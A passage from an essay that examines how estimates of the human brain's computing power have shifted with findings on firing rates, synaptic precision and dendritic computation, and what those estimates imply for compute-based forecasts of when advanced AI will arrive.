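Lennie assumed that single synapses are the same in rats and people. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review from December 2025, reports that some human synapses have larger release sites and bigger stores of signalling chemicals than those of other species. If these synapses also release more of the chemicals with each spike, human spikes use more energy than Lennie thought, and the cortex has enough energy for fewer of them.

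### Why recordings gave higher rates

Average firing rates recorded from neurons in living brains range from 0.01 to 10 per second. Some of the higher averages probably arise because a researcher who lowers an electrode into the brain notices neurons when they fire and can easily miss silent ones. Suppose 90 of 100 neurons fire once every ten seconds and the other 10 fire ten times a second. The true average is about 1.1 per second, but a researcher who finds only the busy cells will report 10.

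Carlsmith cites two reviews of this problem. Shoham and colleagues (2005) mention an estimate that more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Barth and Poulet (2012) drew on methods that do not select for active cells and concluded that traditional recordings may have been strongly biased. Lennie suspected the same of recordings from monkeys, including his own group's, in which 230 neurons from the visual cortex averaged 3 spikes per second.

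The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to use average firing rates between 1 and 10 spikes per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used 1, for example, and Konrad Kording suggested about 10. AI Impacts had combined several kinds of evidence into a best guess of 0.1 to 2. Carlsmith gave most weight to the energy argument and chose 0.1 to 1, partly because Lennie had treated 0.94 as an overestimate. He did not rule out 10, but Lennie would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred for it to be right.

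There is less evidence outside the cortex. Shoham and colleagues name the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum as an exception to the pattern of silent neurons, so the average firing rate for the whole brain could be higher than the cortex's.

For a brain with 10^14 synapses, the choice of rate has this effect:

| Signals per synapse per second | Who used the rate | Signals per second in the whole brain |
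|---|---|---|
| 200 | Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 10 | Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 |
| 1 | Tegmark, 2017; top of Carlsmith's range | 10^14 |
| 0.16 | Lennie, for the cortex | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| 0.1 | bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 |

People who estimated the brain's computing power took years to adopt the lower firing rates. Dix still used 100 signals per second in 2005, two years after Lennie's paper, and Sarpeshkar used 5 in 2010.

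Lower firing rates did not reduce many of the emulation estimates, because a program that updates every synapse at every time-step does the same arithmetic however seldom neurons fire. After 2003, then, the evidence gave good reason to lower synapse-counting estimates but no reason to change emulation estimates of this kind, which widened the gap between the two.

### Twenty-six sizes of synapse

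The number of digits a computer needs when it adds a synapse's weight depends on how finely the brain sets synaptic strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues found a natural experiment that measures that precision in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015).

Researchers reconstructed a block of a rat's hippocampus, about six thousandths of a millimetre on a side, from electron microscope images and looked for places where one axon had formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals and belong to the same receiving cell. If the brain adjusts its synapses precisely, the two should be equally strong, and so about the same size, because a synapse's strength correlates closely with its size.

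The team found ten usable pairs in the block and seven more in tissue from two other rats. The sizes within a pair were nearly identical, with a typical standard deviation of about 8 percent of the pair's average. Sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. The team then asked how many distinct sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer has to tell each from the next 69 percent of the time, a common standard in studies of perception. With 8 percent variation, each size has to be about 17 percent larger than the one before:

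*number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26*

Picking one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26. With a stricter standard of 76 percent, the team found 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalyzed the same block with a different method. They sorted all 288 complete synapses by size into bins, each as wide as the typical variation within a pair, and counted the bins. They got 24 sizes, give or take about five, and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. They concluded that the older method tended to overcount sizes because it assumed that synapse sizes fill the whole range without gaps. The older method was also more sensitive to outliers. Adding one unusually large synapse from an earlier study raised its count to 39, but raised the new method's count only to 25.

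Other parts of the brain may be less precise. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, an earlier paper that used the new method, reports only five sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Multiplying 4.7 bits by the number of synapses in the human brain therefore applies a result from a tiny sample of rat tissue to regions where it may not hold.

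### Why a larger memory does not mean a faster brain

Press reports multiplied the bits per synapse by the number of synapses anyway. IBTimes UK reported that the brain can hold a petabyte (10^15 bytes), as much as the entire World Wide Web. At 4.7 bits each, 10^15 synapses would hold about 0.6 petabytes, and 10^14 synapses would hold a tenth of that. A later theoretical paper gives a reason to doubt any such calculation. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2025) analyses a simple model of memory and finds that the model's synapses interact in what they store, so the total need not equal the number of synapses times the bits in each.

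The best-known figure was a tenfold increase. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* contrasted the 26 sizes with the old classification of synapses as small, medium or large. Futurism's *The Memory Capacity of Human Brain Could be 10 Times More* makes clear that the factor of ten refers to the number of sizes. In bits, the estimate rose from one or two per synapse to 4.7, which is two to five times as many. Even that increase may have been less surprising than it seems, since Sandberg and Bostrom had cited evidence for 3 to 5 bits in 2008, along with lower figures.

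But storage is different from speed. Adding 3.14159 to a running total takes one addition, just as adding 3 does. If synapses store their weights more precisely than people thought, the computer needs more memory to hold longer numbers, but it performs the same number of additions per second. Standard 32-bit floating point numbers are already long enough, since five bits can label 26 sizes. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, and the paired synapses give no reason to think otherwise.

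A single signal can't use all this precision. A spike arriving at a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter, and which spikes succeed is partly random. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out that randomness to within 8 percent. It takes at least 145 if half the spikes succeed, and 1,306 if one in ten does. At one spike per second, that is about two to 22 minutes. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 per second, it would take from 15 minutes to more than two hours.

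The averaging could add some computation for learning, because the synapse has to keep a record of its activity over that time. A program that imitated this would need extra operations per signal, though the paired synapses don't show how many.

More storage raises an estimate of the brain's computing power if the author converts bits directly into operations. Bostrom did this in 1998, when he assumed that each signal carries 5 bits and counted every bit as an operation. The 2025 estimate based on the brain's storage capacity would also rise if that capacity were larger. In both cases the increase would come from the author's conversion rule, even though the brain would be sending no more signals.

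### The net change

The median author before 2000 assumed 10 signals per synapse per second. The middle of Carlsmith's range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.3, thirty times lower. If the true average is 10, Merkle's estimate needs no correction for firing rates, but Kurzweil's 1999 figure is still twenty times too high.

Nothing neuroscientists have learned about neuron counts, synapse counts or firing rates supports a general rise in synapse-counting estimates. To get a higher figure, an author has to assume more operations per signal, as Sarpeshkar did in 2010. If the number of operations per signal is held fixed, the new evidence lowers a typical early estimate by about one and a half orders of magnitude. The reduction ranges from about one order of magnitude to more than three, depending mainly on the firing rate the author started with.

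## Whether findings about dendrites justify higher figures

Research on dendrites, the branches of a neuron that receive signals, is the best reason to allow more operations per signal, or per neuron, than early authors did. Neuroscientists have found that dendrites combine signals in complicated ways before a neuron fires. Dettmers relied on such findings when he estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 operations per second, a hundred thousand times Kurzweil's figure of 10^16.

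### How dendrites combine signals

The simplest model of a neuron, called a point neuron, has no dendrites. It adds up all its signals regardless of where on the cell they arrive.

In a real neuron, a signal's effect depends on where it arrives. Two signals on the same stretch of dendrite can have a larger or smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects, partly because of the branch's shape and electrical resistance. Dendrites also contain channels that open when the local voltage rises and let in more current, which raises the voltage further. If enough signals reach one branch at about the same time, they can set off a dendritic spike, a pulse that starts in the branch and may or may not make the whole cell fire. NMDA receptors, found at many synapses, strengthen the effect because they let through much more current when the voltage around them is already high.

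If a branch needs five signals at once to produce a dendritic spike, ten signals spread across ten branches produce no dendritic spikes, but ten signals split evenly between two branches produce two. A point neuron would respond the same way in both cases.

Imitating this need not take much more computing. Carlsmith compared a point neuron that has 1,000 inputs with a neuron whose 1,000 inputs are divided among ten branches. He allowed one operation for each addition and ten for each nonlinear step, such as applying a threshold:

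*point neuron: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations*

*ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations*

The branches add only 11 percent to the computation required. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the tree shape of dendrites generally limits how much computation they add. A tree can't have more places where signals combine nonlinearly than it has inputs. Even with one such place for every input, the computation required would rise only about elevenfold.

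That limit applies to a program that processes every synapse at every time-step, but a synapse-counting estimate includes operations only for spikes that arrive. With 1,000 synapses each receiving one spike per second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average. If the program also has to update 100 branches every millisecond, at one operation each, the neuron takes about a hundred times as much computing as it would for the spikes alone. This matters more at the lower firing rates that neuroscientists now accept, because work done between spikes then makes up a larger share of the total computing.

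### What researchers found

In 2003, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel tested whether a simple network could predict the response of a neuron with dendrites. They gave many different patterns of input to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex. According to Carlsmith's summary, a network with one layer, which adds up all the inputs and applies a single nonlinear step, explained 82 percent of the variance in the cell's response. A network with two layers, which first applies a separate nonlinear step to each group of inputs, explained 94 percent. The dendrites clearly mattered, but a second layer of this kind adds little computation, as the ten-branch example shows.

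Moore and colleagues recorded from the dendrites of living rats in 2017. Dendritic spikes were five times as frequent as spikes from the cell body during deep sleep, and ten times as frequent while the rats explored. The team suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy that brain tissue uses. If so, the brain's energy supply could probably support fewer ordinary spikes than Lennie calculated. Press reports went further and claimed that the brain might have a hundred times the computing capacity people had assumed.

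The recordings don't support a figure that high. Suppose each neuron fires once a second and has 100 branches, each of which produces ten dendritic spikes a second. The brain's 10^11 neurons would then produce 10^14 dendritic spikes per second. At the same firing rate, 10^14 synapses would receive about as many ordinary signals. If each signal and each dendritic spike counts as one operation, including the dendritic spikes would double the estimate. A hundredfold increase would require about 100 operations per dendritic spike, and the recordings give no information about that number.

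In 2020, Gidon and colleagues reported an unusual dendritic spike in neurons from the upper layers of the human cortex. The spike is strongest when the input just reaches the threshold and weakens as the input grows. A dendritic branch can therefore respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, a function called "exclusive or" (XOR). The finding changed ideas about what one neuron can do, because a single standard unit of an artificial network can't compute XOR, but a computer can do it in one operation.

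A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions also uses complicated biology to compute something simple. Researchers think electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication. Carlsmith points out that a program could do this arithmetic directly, without simulating those processes.

### A deep network for one neuron

The strongest evidence for a very high estimate comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London, who measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. They published the study in 2021, after earlier versions had appeared online. They sent random spikes to the synapses of a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, then trained networks to predict the voltage at the cell body and the timing of the cell's spikes to the millisecond.

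A network needed five to eight layers to match the simulated neuron well. The version Carlsmith examined had seven layers, each with 128 channels, and explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the neuron's voltage. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the way NMDA receptors respond to voltage.

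Carlsmith worked out how much computing the seven-layer network uses, and the study's lead author told him that the result looked about right. Each layer combines 35 time-steps from every channel that feeds into it:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, per millisecond | 1,278 inputs × 35 × 128 | 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps |
| Other six layers, per millisecond | 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 | 3.4 million multiply-and-add steps |
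| One neuron, per second | about 10^7 steps × 2 operations × 1,000 | 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s |
| Whole brain | 2 × 10^10 × 10^11 neurons | 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s |

The total is two million times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough.

The last multiplication treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. By Dettmers's count, 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, tiny neurons with about four dendrites and 15 inputs each. Multiplying the network's computation by only the cortex's 16 billion neurons lowers the total to 3 × 10^20.

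Even that may be weak evidence of how much computation a neuron does. Carlsmith notes that a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can, even though predicting the hurricane may require one.

### How Dettmers reached the same number

Dettmers had published almost the same total, 1.075 × 10^21, in 2015. The match doesn't confirm either total, because the two calculations start from different parts of the brain. Dettmers concluded that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing, whereas Beniaguev's team imitated a type of neuron found in the cortex. If every neuron in the cortex required as much computation as the seven-layer network, the cortex alone would need 3 × 10^20, more than a quarter of Dettmers's total, which doesn't fit his conclusion.

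He raised older estimates because experiments published in 2013 had shown that dendritic spikes help neurons in the visual cortex of living animals respond selectively to what the animal sees. He likened a neuron that has dendritic spikes to a convolutional network, a type of artificial network that slides small grids of weights, called filters, over its input. He gave each granule cell a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 weights, for three branches on each of four dendrites over five time-steps. He used 10 × 1,000 × 5 for the much larger Purkinje cells, which receive the granule cells' signals.

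The discovery about dendrites does not determine the size of Dettmers's estimate. He wrote that brain simulations model the same electrical signals with a rough method that takes little computing and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He instead chose convolution, which he described as computationally very complex, because a program can learn a filter's weights through training. That may be a good reason for a machine learning researcher to prefer convolution, but it is not evidence that the brain needs the extra operations.

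Some of his other numbers are doubtful too. He estimated that the whole brain has about 10^13 synapses, but he also gave the average neuron in the cerebellum 25,000 synapses, which would make about 1.6 × 10^15 in the cerebellum alone. He assumed that most neurons complete a cycle of receiving inputs and firing 50 to 1,000 times a second, which is at least 300 times the average firing rate that Lennie calculated for the cortex.

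Dettmers called his estimate a lower bound because it left out protein signalling, gene regulation and other processes inside the cell. He defended it in replies to readers under the post, without withdrawing or revising it. One reader mentioned a talk in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, put the brain at 10^18 to 10^20 operations per second. That range is below Dettmers's supposed minimum, but it is also far above most estimates of the computing power needed to do what the brain does.

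### A smaller network for the same neuron

The seven-layer network has no memory, so it has to reprocess the recent past at every millisecond. A neuron carries traces of earlier signals in its voltage and chemistry. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this difference explained why the network had to be so large.

The ELM neuron model keeps about 20 memory values that fade at different speeds. Every millisecond, a small network updates them from the new input and their previous values. A version with branches first adds up neighbouring inputs on each branch, then passes the totals to the small network.

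Spieler and colleagues trained the ELM neuron on data released by Beniaguev's team. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it did not. Beniaguev's team had treated an AUC of 0.991 as good enough. The last column below converts each model to a whole-brain figure, assuming that every parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond and that the brain has 10^11 such neurons.

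| Model | Parameters | AUC | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, without dendrites | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10^17 |
| ELM with branches, smallest version | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 10^18 |
| ELM with branches, standard version | 8,104 | at least 0.991 | 2 × 10^18 |
| ELM without branches | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 10^19 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^19 |
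| Convolutional network | 10 million | about 0.991 | 2 × 10^21 |

The smallest ELM neuron matches the convolutional network's accuracy on the same simulated cell but gives a whole-brain figure almost 2,000 times lower. Most of the 2 × 10^21 therefore came from using an unsuitable network. Beniaguev's team had called the size of their network an upper bound and released the data partly so that others could look for smaller ones.

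The integrate-and-fire model, a point neuron, ranks about 9 percent of pairs of milliseconds in the wrong order, compared with less than 1 percent for the smallest ELM neuron. This is good evidence that dendrites matter. But the smallest ELM neuron has only about four times as many parameters, well within Amodei's elevenfold limit.

The table's remaining figures are high mainly because they include computation for every connection at every millisecond. With 1,280 synapses per neuron and one signal per second at each, a synapse-counting estimate would be only about 10^14. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect inputs over several time-steps and then calculate all at once when the neuron would have fired. Nobody has shown how much computation this would save in a neuron with active dendrites.

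### How exact the imitation has to be

All these models are built to predict a neuron's spikes to the millisecond. If the brain uses only the average rate of firing over a longer period, a cruder model would do. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether it does. Exact timing clearly matters for some senses, such as a barn owl's hearing. On the other hand, adding a single spike to a large simulated network can reorganise all its activity within half a second, while real brains tolerate plenty of noise. Carlsmith guessed that rates are enough in many contexts, though not in all.

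Simple models can also predict a neuron's behaviour well when the input resembles what it would receive in a living brain. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues simulated a pyramidal neuron from the upper layers of the cortex and checked the simulation against recordings from living animals. With realistic input, a simple model that added up all the signals and applied one nonlinear step to the total predicted the simulated cell's voltage with more than 90 percent accuracy. Beniaguev's team had used random input, which may have produced behaviour that is rare in living brains.

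Simple models have had mixed success at predicting the spikes of real neurons. In one study that Carlsmith lists, a simple threshold model predicted 90.5 percent of the spiking activity of a neuron in a living animal's visual pathway. In another, an integrate-and-fire model predicted only 59.6 percent of a pyramidal neuron's spikes in response to a random injected current. Many tests of this kind send current straight into the cell body, so they bypass whatever the dendrites do. Researchers also have no reliable way to record all the signals that reach a neuron's dendrites in a living brain, so they can't be sure that any test input is realistic.

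A neuron model with a high score may still miss what matters. Carlsmith compared these models to a program that predicts the volume, common sounds and turn-taking in a conversation but can't produce a meaningful sentence. The safest test would be to replace a neuron with its model and see whether the circuit still does its job, but for most neurons nobody knows what the circuit's job is.

### Carlsmith's allowance for firing decisions

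Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to decide when neurons fire separately from the computing needed at synapses. His examples range from a simple artificial unit to a detailed biological simulation:

| Model | Operations per neuron | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial network | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 per millisecond | 10^15 |
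| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 per tenth of a millisecond | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network | 10^7 per millisecond | 10^21 |
| Detailed simulation of a layer 5 neuron | roughly 10^10 per millisecond | 10^24 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. The form used here treats the whole cell as one compartment without dendrites. Carlsmith thought the model was probably more detailed than necessary, so he used its 10^17 as his high estimate. His low estimate was 10^13, and he considered 10^15 a decent default, partly because Izhikevich's model reproduces many known firing patterns that an integrate-and-fire model can't. This range matches his range for the synapses, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, because he assumed that a program has to update neurons at every time-step.

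He called dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty in this part of his estimate. He gave the seven-layer network limited weight because it was a single unpublished result at the time and a smaller network might do the same job. The ELM neuron has since shown that a smaller network can. If every neuron in the cortex needs as much computing as the smallest ELM neuron, the total is about 2 × 10^17, just above his high estimate. To justify a much higher figure, someone would have to show that the brain depends on details the ELM neuron misses.

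His experts disagreed about how simple a neuron model could be. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, were adequate. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, recalled estimates that about five dendritic sub-units per neuron would be enough. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous system, doubted that very simple models would do. Shaul Druckmann was sceptical of arguments that small networks could capture dendrites with little computation, and thought that even the detailed simulations were not obviously adequate. Erik De Schutter thought that many common simplifications were habits without a solid scientific basis. Several admitted that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, training, or wanting one's own research to be important.

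### Human neurons and the test of a single cell

Much of the early work used simulated rat neurons, so human neurons could need more computing to simulate. Their dendrites are larger. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, gives an average total length of 11.6 millimetres for the dendrites of a pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of the human cortex, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents.

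In July 2026, a group that included Beniaguev, Segev and London published a comparison of 12 simulated rat neurons and 12 simulated human ones. They trained the same three-layer network to imitate each neuron, and gave the neuron a higher score the worse the network did. A score of 0 corresponds to an AUC of 0.999, and a score of 1 to an AUC of 0.9. In *FCI neuron TCNs*, the study's data release (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026), the rat neurons score from 0.19 to 0.25 and the human neurons from 0.31 to 0.43, so every human neuron was harder to imitate than any of the rat neurons. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, an earlier version of the study, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the number and behaviour of NMDA receptors.

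The difference is consistent but small. The scores mean that the network ranked about 0.3 percent of pairs of milliseconds wrongly for the rat neurons and 0.6 percent for the human ones, using the same number of operations for both. Removing the extra errors might require a larger network, but nothing in these scores suggests it would have to be several orders of magnitude larger. The simulated dendrites also had no voltage-gated channels, so the study leaves out the unusual dendritic spikes that Gidon's team found in human cells.

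Segev called a human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device" in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026). The release equates how hard a neuron is to imitate with how much computing power it has, but the ELM neuron shows that the difficulty depends heavily on which network imitates it.

Larger dendrites may help the brain without adding computation inside each cell. *Of mice and men* (2025), a study that reconstructed the upper layers of mouse and human cortex by computer, found that human neurons form more complex networks despite being more thinly spread. It attributed this to the shape of their dendrites. An estimate based on counting synapses already includes these connections if the count is right.

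Beniaguev's team proposed testing a neuron's power more directly, by teaching one to do a job that people associate with a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agreed that success at a task thought to require a very large network would be very strong evidence for high estimates. Christiano was very sceptical that a living neuron could recognise digits.

Aizenbud, Beniaguev and colleagues have since tried something similar with a simulated neuron, according to their June 2026 abstract, reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2026). They trained a deep network to mimic a detailed model of a rat layer 5 neuron, then used the network to work out how to adjust the strengths and positions of the model neuron's synapses. The simulated neuron learned to classify images and sounds much more accurately than models without dendrites. It also solved XOR and 10-bit parity (deciding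 whether the number of ones among ten binary digits is odd). It did much worse when the team removed the NMDA effects or collapsed the dendrites.

This is better evidence of a neuron's ability than the size of a network that imitates the neuron, since the cell itself does the task. But the researchers used a mathematical procedure to set its synapses, and they have not shown that a living neuron could learn the same settings. Some of the tasks also require little computing. A computer can solve 10-bit parity with nine XOR operations, so the result doesn't support the seven-layer network's figure of 10^7 multiply-and-add steps per millisecond.

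Complex neurons may nevertheless be a good use of limited resources. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) divided a fixed number of parameters among many simple ELM neurons or fewer, more complex ones. They tested the networks on adding spoken digits and on predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. Neurons of intermediate complexity did best on both tasks. When they quadrupled the parameters in one text experiment, the best network went from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. This suggests that a brain of point neurons would be less capable than a real brain with the same number of cells, so an estimate that ignores dendrites entirely may be too low. Spieler and colleagues caution that parameters are not a direct measure of the energy a living neuron uses, which limits what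 the result can show about biology.

### Whether estimates rose after the findings

If the findings about dendrites pushed estimates up, higher figures should have appeared soon after the main studies. This happened at most twice. In 2005, two years after Poirazi, Brannon and Mel's study, Kurzweil gave a figure of 10^19, which allows for dendrites but applies only to emulating the brain. Dettmers published his figure of 10^21 two years after the 2013 experiments and named dendritic spikes as one of his main reasons.

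Dettmers's timing also fits the suspicion that people raised their estimates because computers had caught up. The fastest computer had passed Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 in 2011, and Dettmers was arguing against Kurzweil's forecasts. But he cited new evidence about the brain, which is a legitimate reason to raise an estimate, though it supports a much smaller increase than the one he made.

The later findings had no visible effect on the central values. Moore's team reported frequent dendritic spikes in 2017, the same year Tegmark suggested that 10^15 might be enough. Drexler put the brain below 10^15 in 2019. In 2020, Carlsmith converted the seven-layer network to a whole-brain figure himself and still settled on 10^15. The median, excluding the "detail" estimates, fell from 10^16 in 2002–2012 to 10^15 in 2015–2026, while the evidence for complex dendrites was growing.

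## What drift would mean for forecasts of AI

A compute-anchored timeline is a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, based on when computing reaches a level derived from the brain. Moravec and Kurzweil both made such forecasts. If the brain figure is too low, the forecast date is too early, but usually by less than the size of the error suggests, because computing grows exponentially:

*delay in years = log10(rise in the figure) ÷ log10(yearly growth in computing)*

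For example, suppose the figure rises a thousandfold, from 10^15 to 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that supercomputer power grows tenfold every 3.9 years. At that rate, the delay is three times 3.9, or about 12 years. They also calculated that the computing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 5.6 years, which would make the delay about 17 years.

Recent forecasters mostly use effective compute, which also counts improvements in software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If companies use 3.6 times as much computing each year, and better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to a third, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year. The table shows the delay in years at four growth rates:

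| Rise in the figure | Computing per dollar | Top supercomputers | Effective compute, 3.6 times a year | Effective compute, 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 times | 17 | 12 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 34 | 23 | 11 | 5.8 |

The bottom row is the gap between Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 and Dettmers's of 10^21. At the fastest growth rate, even a gap that large would shift a forecast by less than six years.

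The last two columns apply to training an AI system, and the cost of running a finished one falls at a different rate. The delays they show may also be too short, because a higher brain figure implies a larger neural network, which usually needs more examples to learn from. If the number of examples rises in proportion to the size of the network, a tenfold rise in the brain figure makes training a hundred times as expensive, which doubles every delay in those two columns.

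### From a brain figure to the cost of training

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known recent AI timeline based on computing power. The blogger Scott Alexander explained her model step by step in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

She took Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^15 FLOP/s, and raised it tenfold, to 10^16, to allow for engineers' designs being less efficient than evolution's. This allowance is rough, because it came partly from a table by Christiano in which estimates of nature's advantage over human designs span five orders of magnitude.

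Cotra then worked out how many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) a neural network running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have. At about ten operations per second for each parameter, it would have about 10^15, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

The cost of training such a network depends on what Cotra called the horizon, roughly how long the system has to act before it finds out how well it did. A slot machine gives its result in a second, but someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Cotra had no firm answer for human-level AI, so she used three horizons, of minutes, hours and years, each a thousand times as expensive as the one before. She added three estimates that start from other biological quantities:

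| What the estimate starts from | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| A human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| The human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

These figures are total amounts of computation, whereas a brain figure is a speed. The childhood estimate, for instance, is 10^15 operations per second for about 10^9 seconds. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^20 animals by 10^5 operations per second each and by 10^16 seconds, treating every animal as a nematode worm because worms so outnumber everything else. (The weights, as Alexander lists them, add up to 90 percent.)

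In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years from then on. From these assumptions, she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. By transformative AI she meant AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution.

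### Whether adding training moved the goalpost

The fastest computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011. If Cotra had used Moravec's method with her own figure, she would have dated human-level AI to nine years before she wrote. Her date of 2052 therefore depends on the cost of training. A critic could say that a forecaster set a new target once computers had matched the brain.

Existing AI systems show that a computer powerful enough to run a system may be far too slow to train it. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, yet Alexander estimates that running it requires a machine perhaps ten times as powerful as an average desktop. Training it on such a machine would have taken tens or hundreds of years.

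Moravec could hardly have allowed for the computing needed for training in 1988. As Yudkowsky points out in his defence, a chess program at the time could play as soon as a programmer had written it. Neural networks with more than a few layers didn't work, and nobody used millions of times as much computing to train a system as to run it. The need for a separate training phase that used so much computing became clear only after 2006 or so, when researchers learned to train deep networks. That was new evidence about AI, not about the brain, and Cotra kept Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

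The size of the training requirement is much less certain than its existence. The choice of horizon alone can change it a millionfold. After 2025, Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year (1.3 from cheaper computing, times 1.3 from better algorithms, times 1.4 from higher spending). At that rate, choosing a horizon of years instead of minutes delays the forecast date by about 15 years. A forecaster who wanted a later date could therefore get one by choosing a longer horizon, without changing the brain estimate. Cotra gave the most weight to the middle horizon.

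### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that adding the computation needed for training repeated Moravec's mistake. His 2021 essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec first estimates the operations a brain performs. Somebody on the internet then corrects him by estimating the operations evolution used to produce brains, about 10^43. Open Philanthropy corrects that estimate with one based on training brain-sized networks. Each newcomer believes that the previous forecaster's only mistake was picking the wrong biological quantity.

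Yudkowsky himself thought that no biological quantity could be used to forecast when AI will arrive, because AI uses computation so differently from a brain. He compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use power. They know far less about how each uses computation, and Yudkowsky argued that this ignorance is no reason to expect the two amounts to match.

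He thought the date depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but not the second or third. Because knowledge accumulates, he expected the computing requirement to keep falling, eventually below what the brain uses. Chips can perform billions of sequential steps per second, whereas a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second.

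Cotra's model included better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate of improvement could represent them. He argued that if algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, a program using only 2006 methods should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. He thought this was plainly false, since some old methods stop improving however much computing they get.

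In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to Open Philanthropy, answered that computing has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing probably explains more of the progress. Much new software also exists because faster machines made it worth inventing. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each method has a range within which more computing helps, and that new methods mainly extend this range.

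Christiano gave an example from chess. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. So hardware looks more important for playing at the 1995 level, but software looks more important for playing at the 2015 level, because the old programs can't reach that level on any realistic machine. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the task, and nobody knows which existing task is the right guide to human-level AI.

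Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponents point out a weakness in his own position. If we can learn nothing from the brain about how much computing AI needs, he can't also use the comparison to show that Cotra's date is too late. He granted that there was "some justice" in this, and wrote that the biological estimate was uninformative and that he believed for other reasons that AI would come sooner.

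### Always thirty years away

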